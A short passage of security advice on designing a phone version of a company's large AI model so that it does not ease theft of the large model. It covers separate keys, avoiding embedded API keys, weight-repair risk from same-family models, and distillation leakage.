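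The phone version must not make the large model easier to steal or use. The two should have separate encryption keys and watermark secrets, and the app shouldn't contain a permanent API key, because anyone who takes the app apart could use it at the company's expense. A small model from the same family can also help a thief repair damaged parts of the large one, as Brown and colleagues found with Qwen models. Distilling the large model to make the phone version would also give away some of the large model's abilities. The company could avoid both problems by fine-tuning an open model on its own data for the phones. A thief would then gain only the fine-tuning, since anyone can download the open model.
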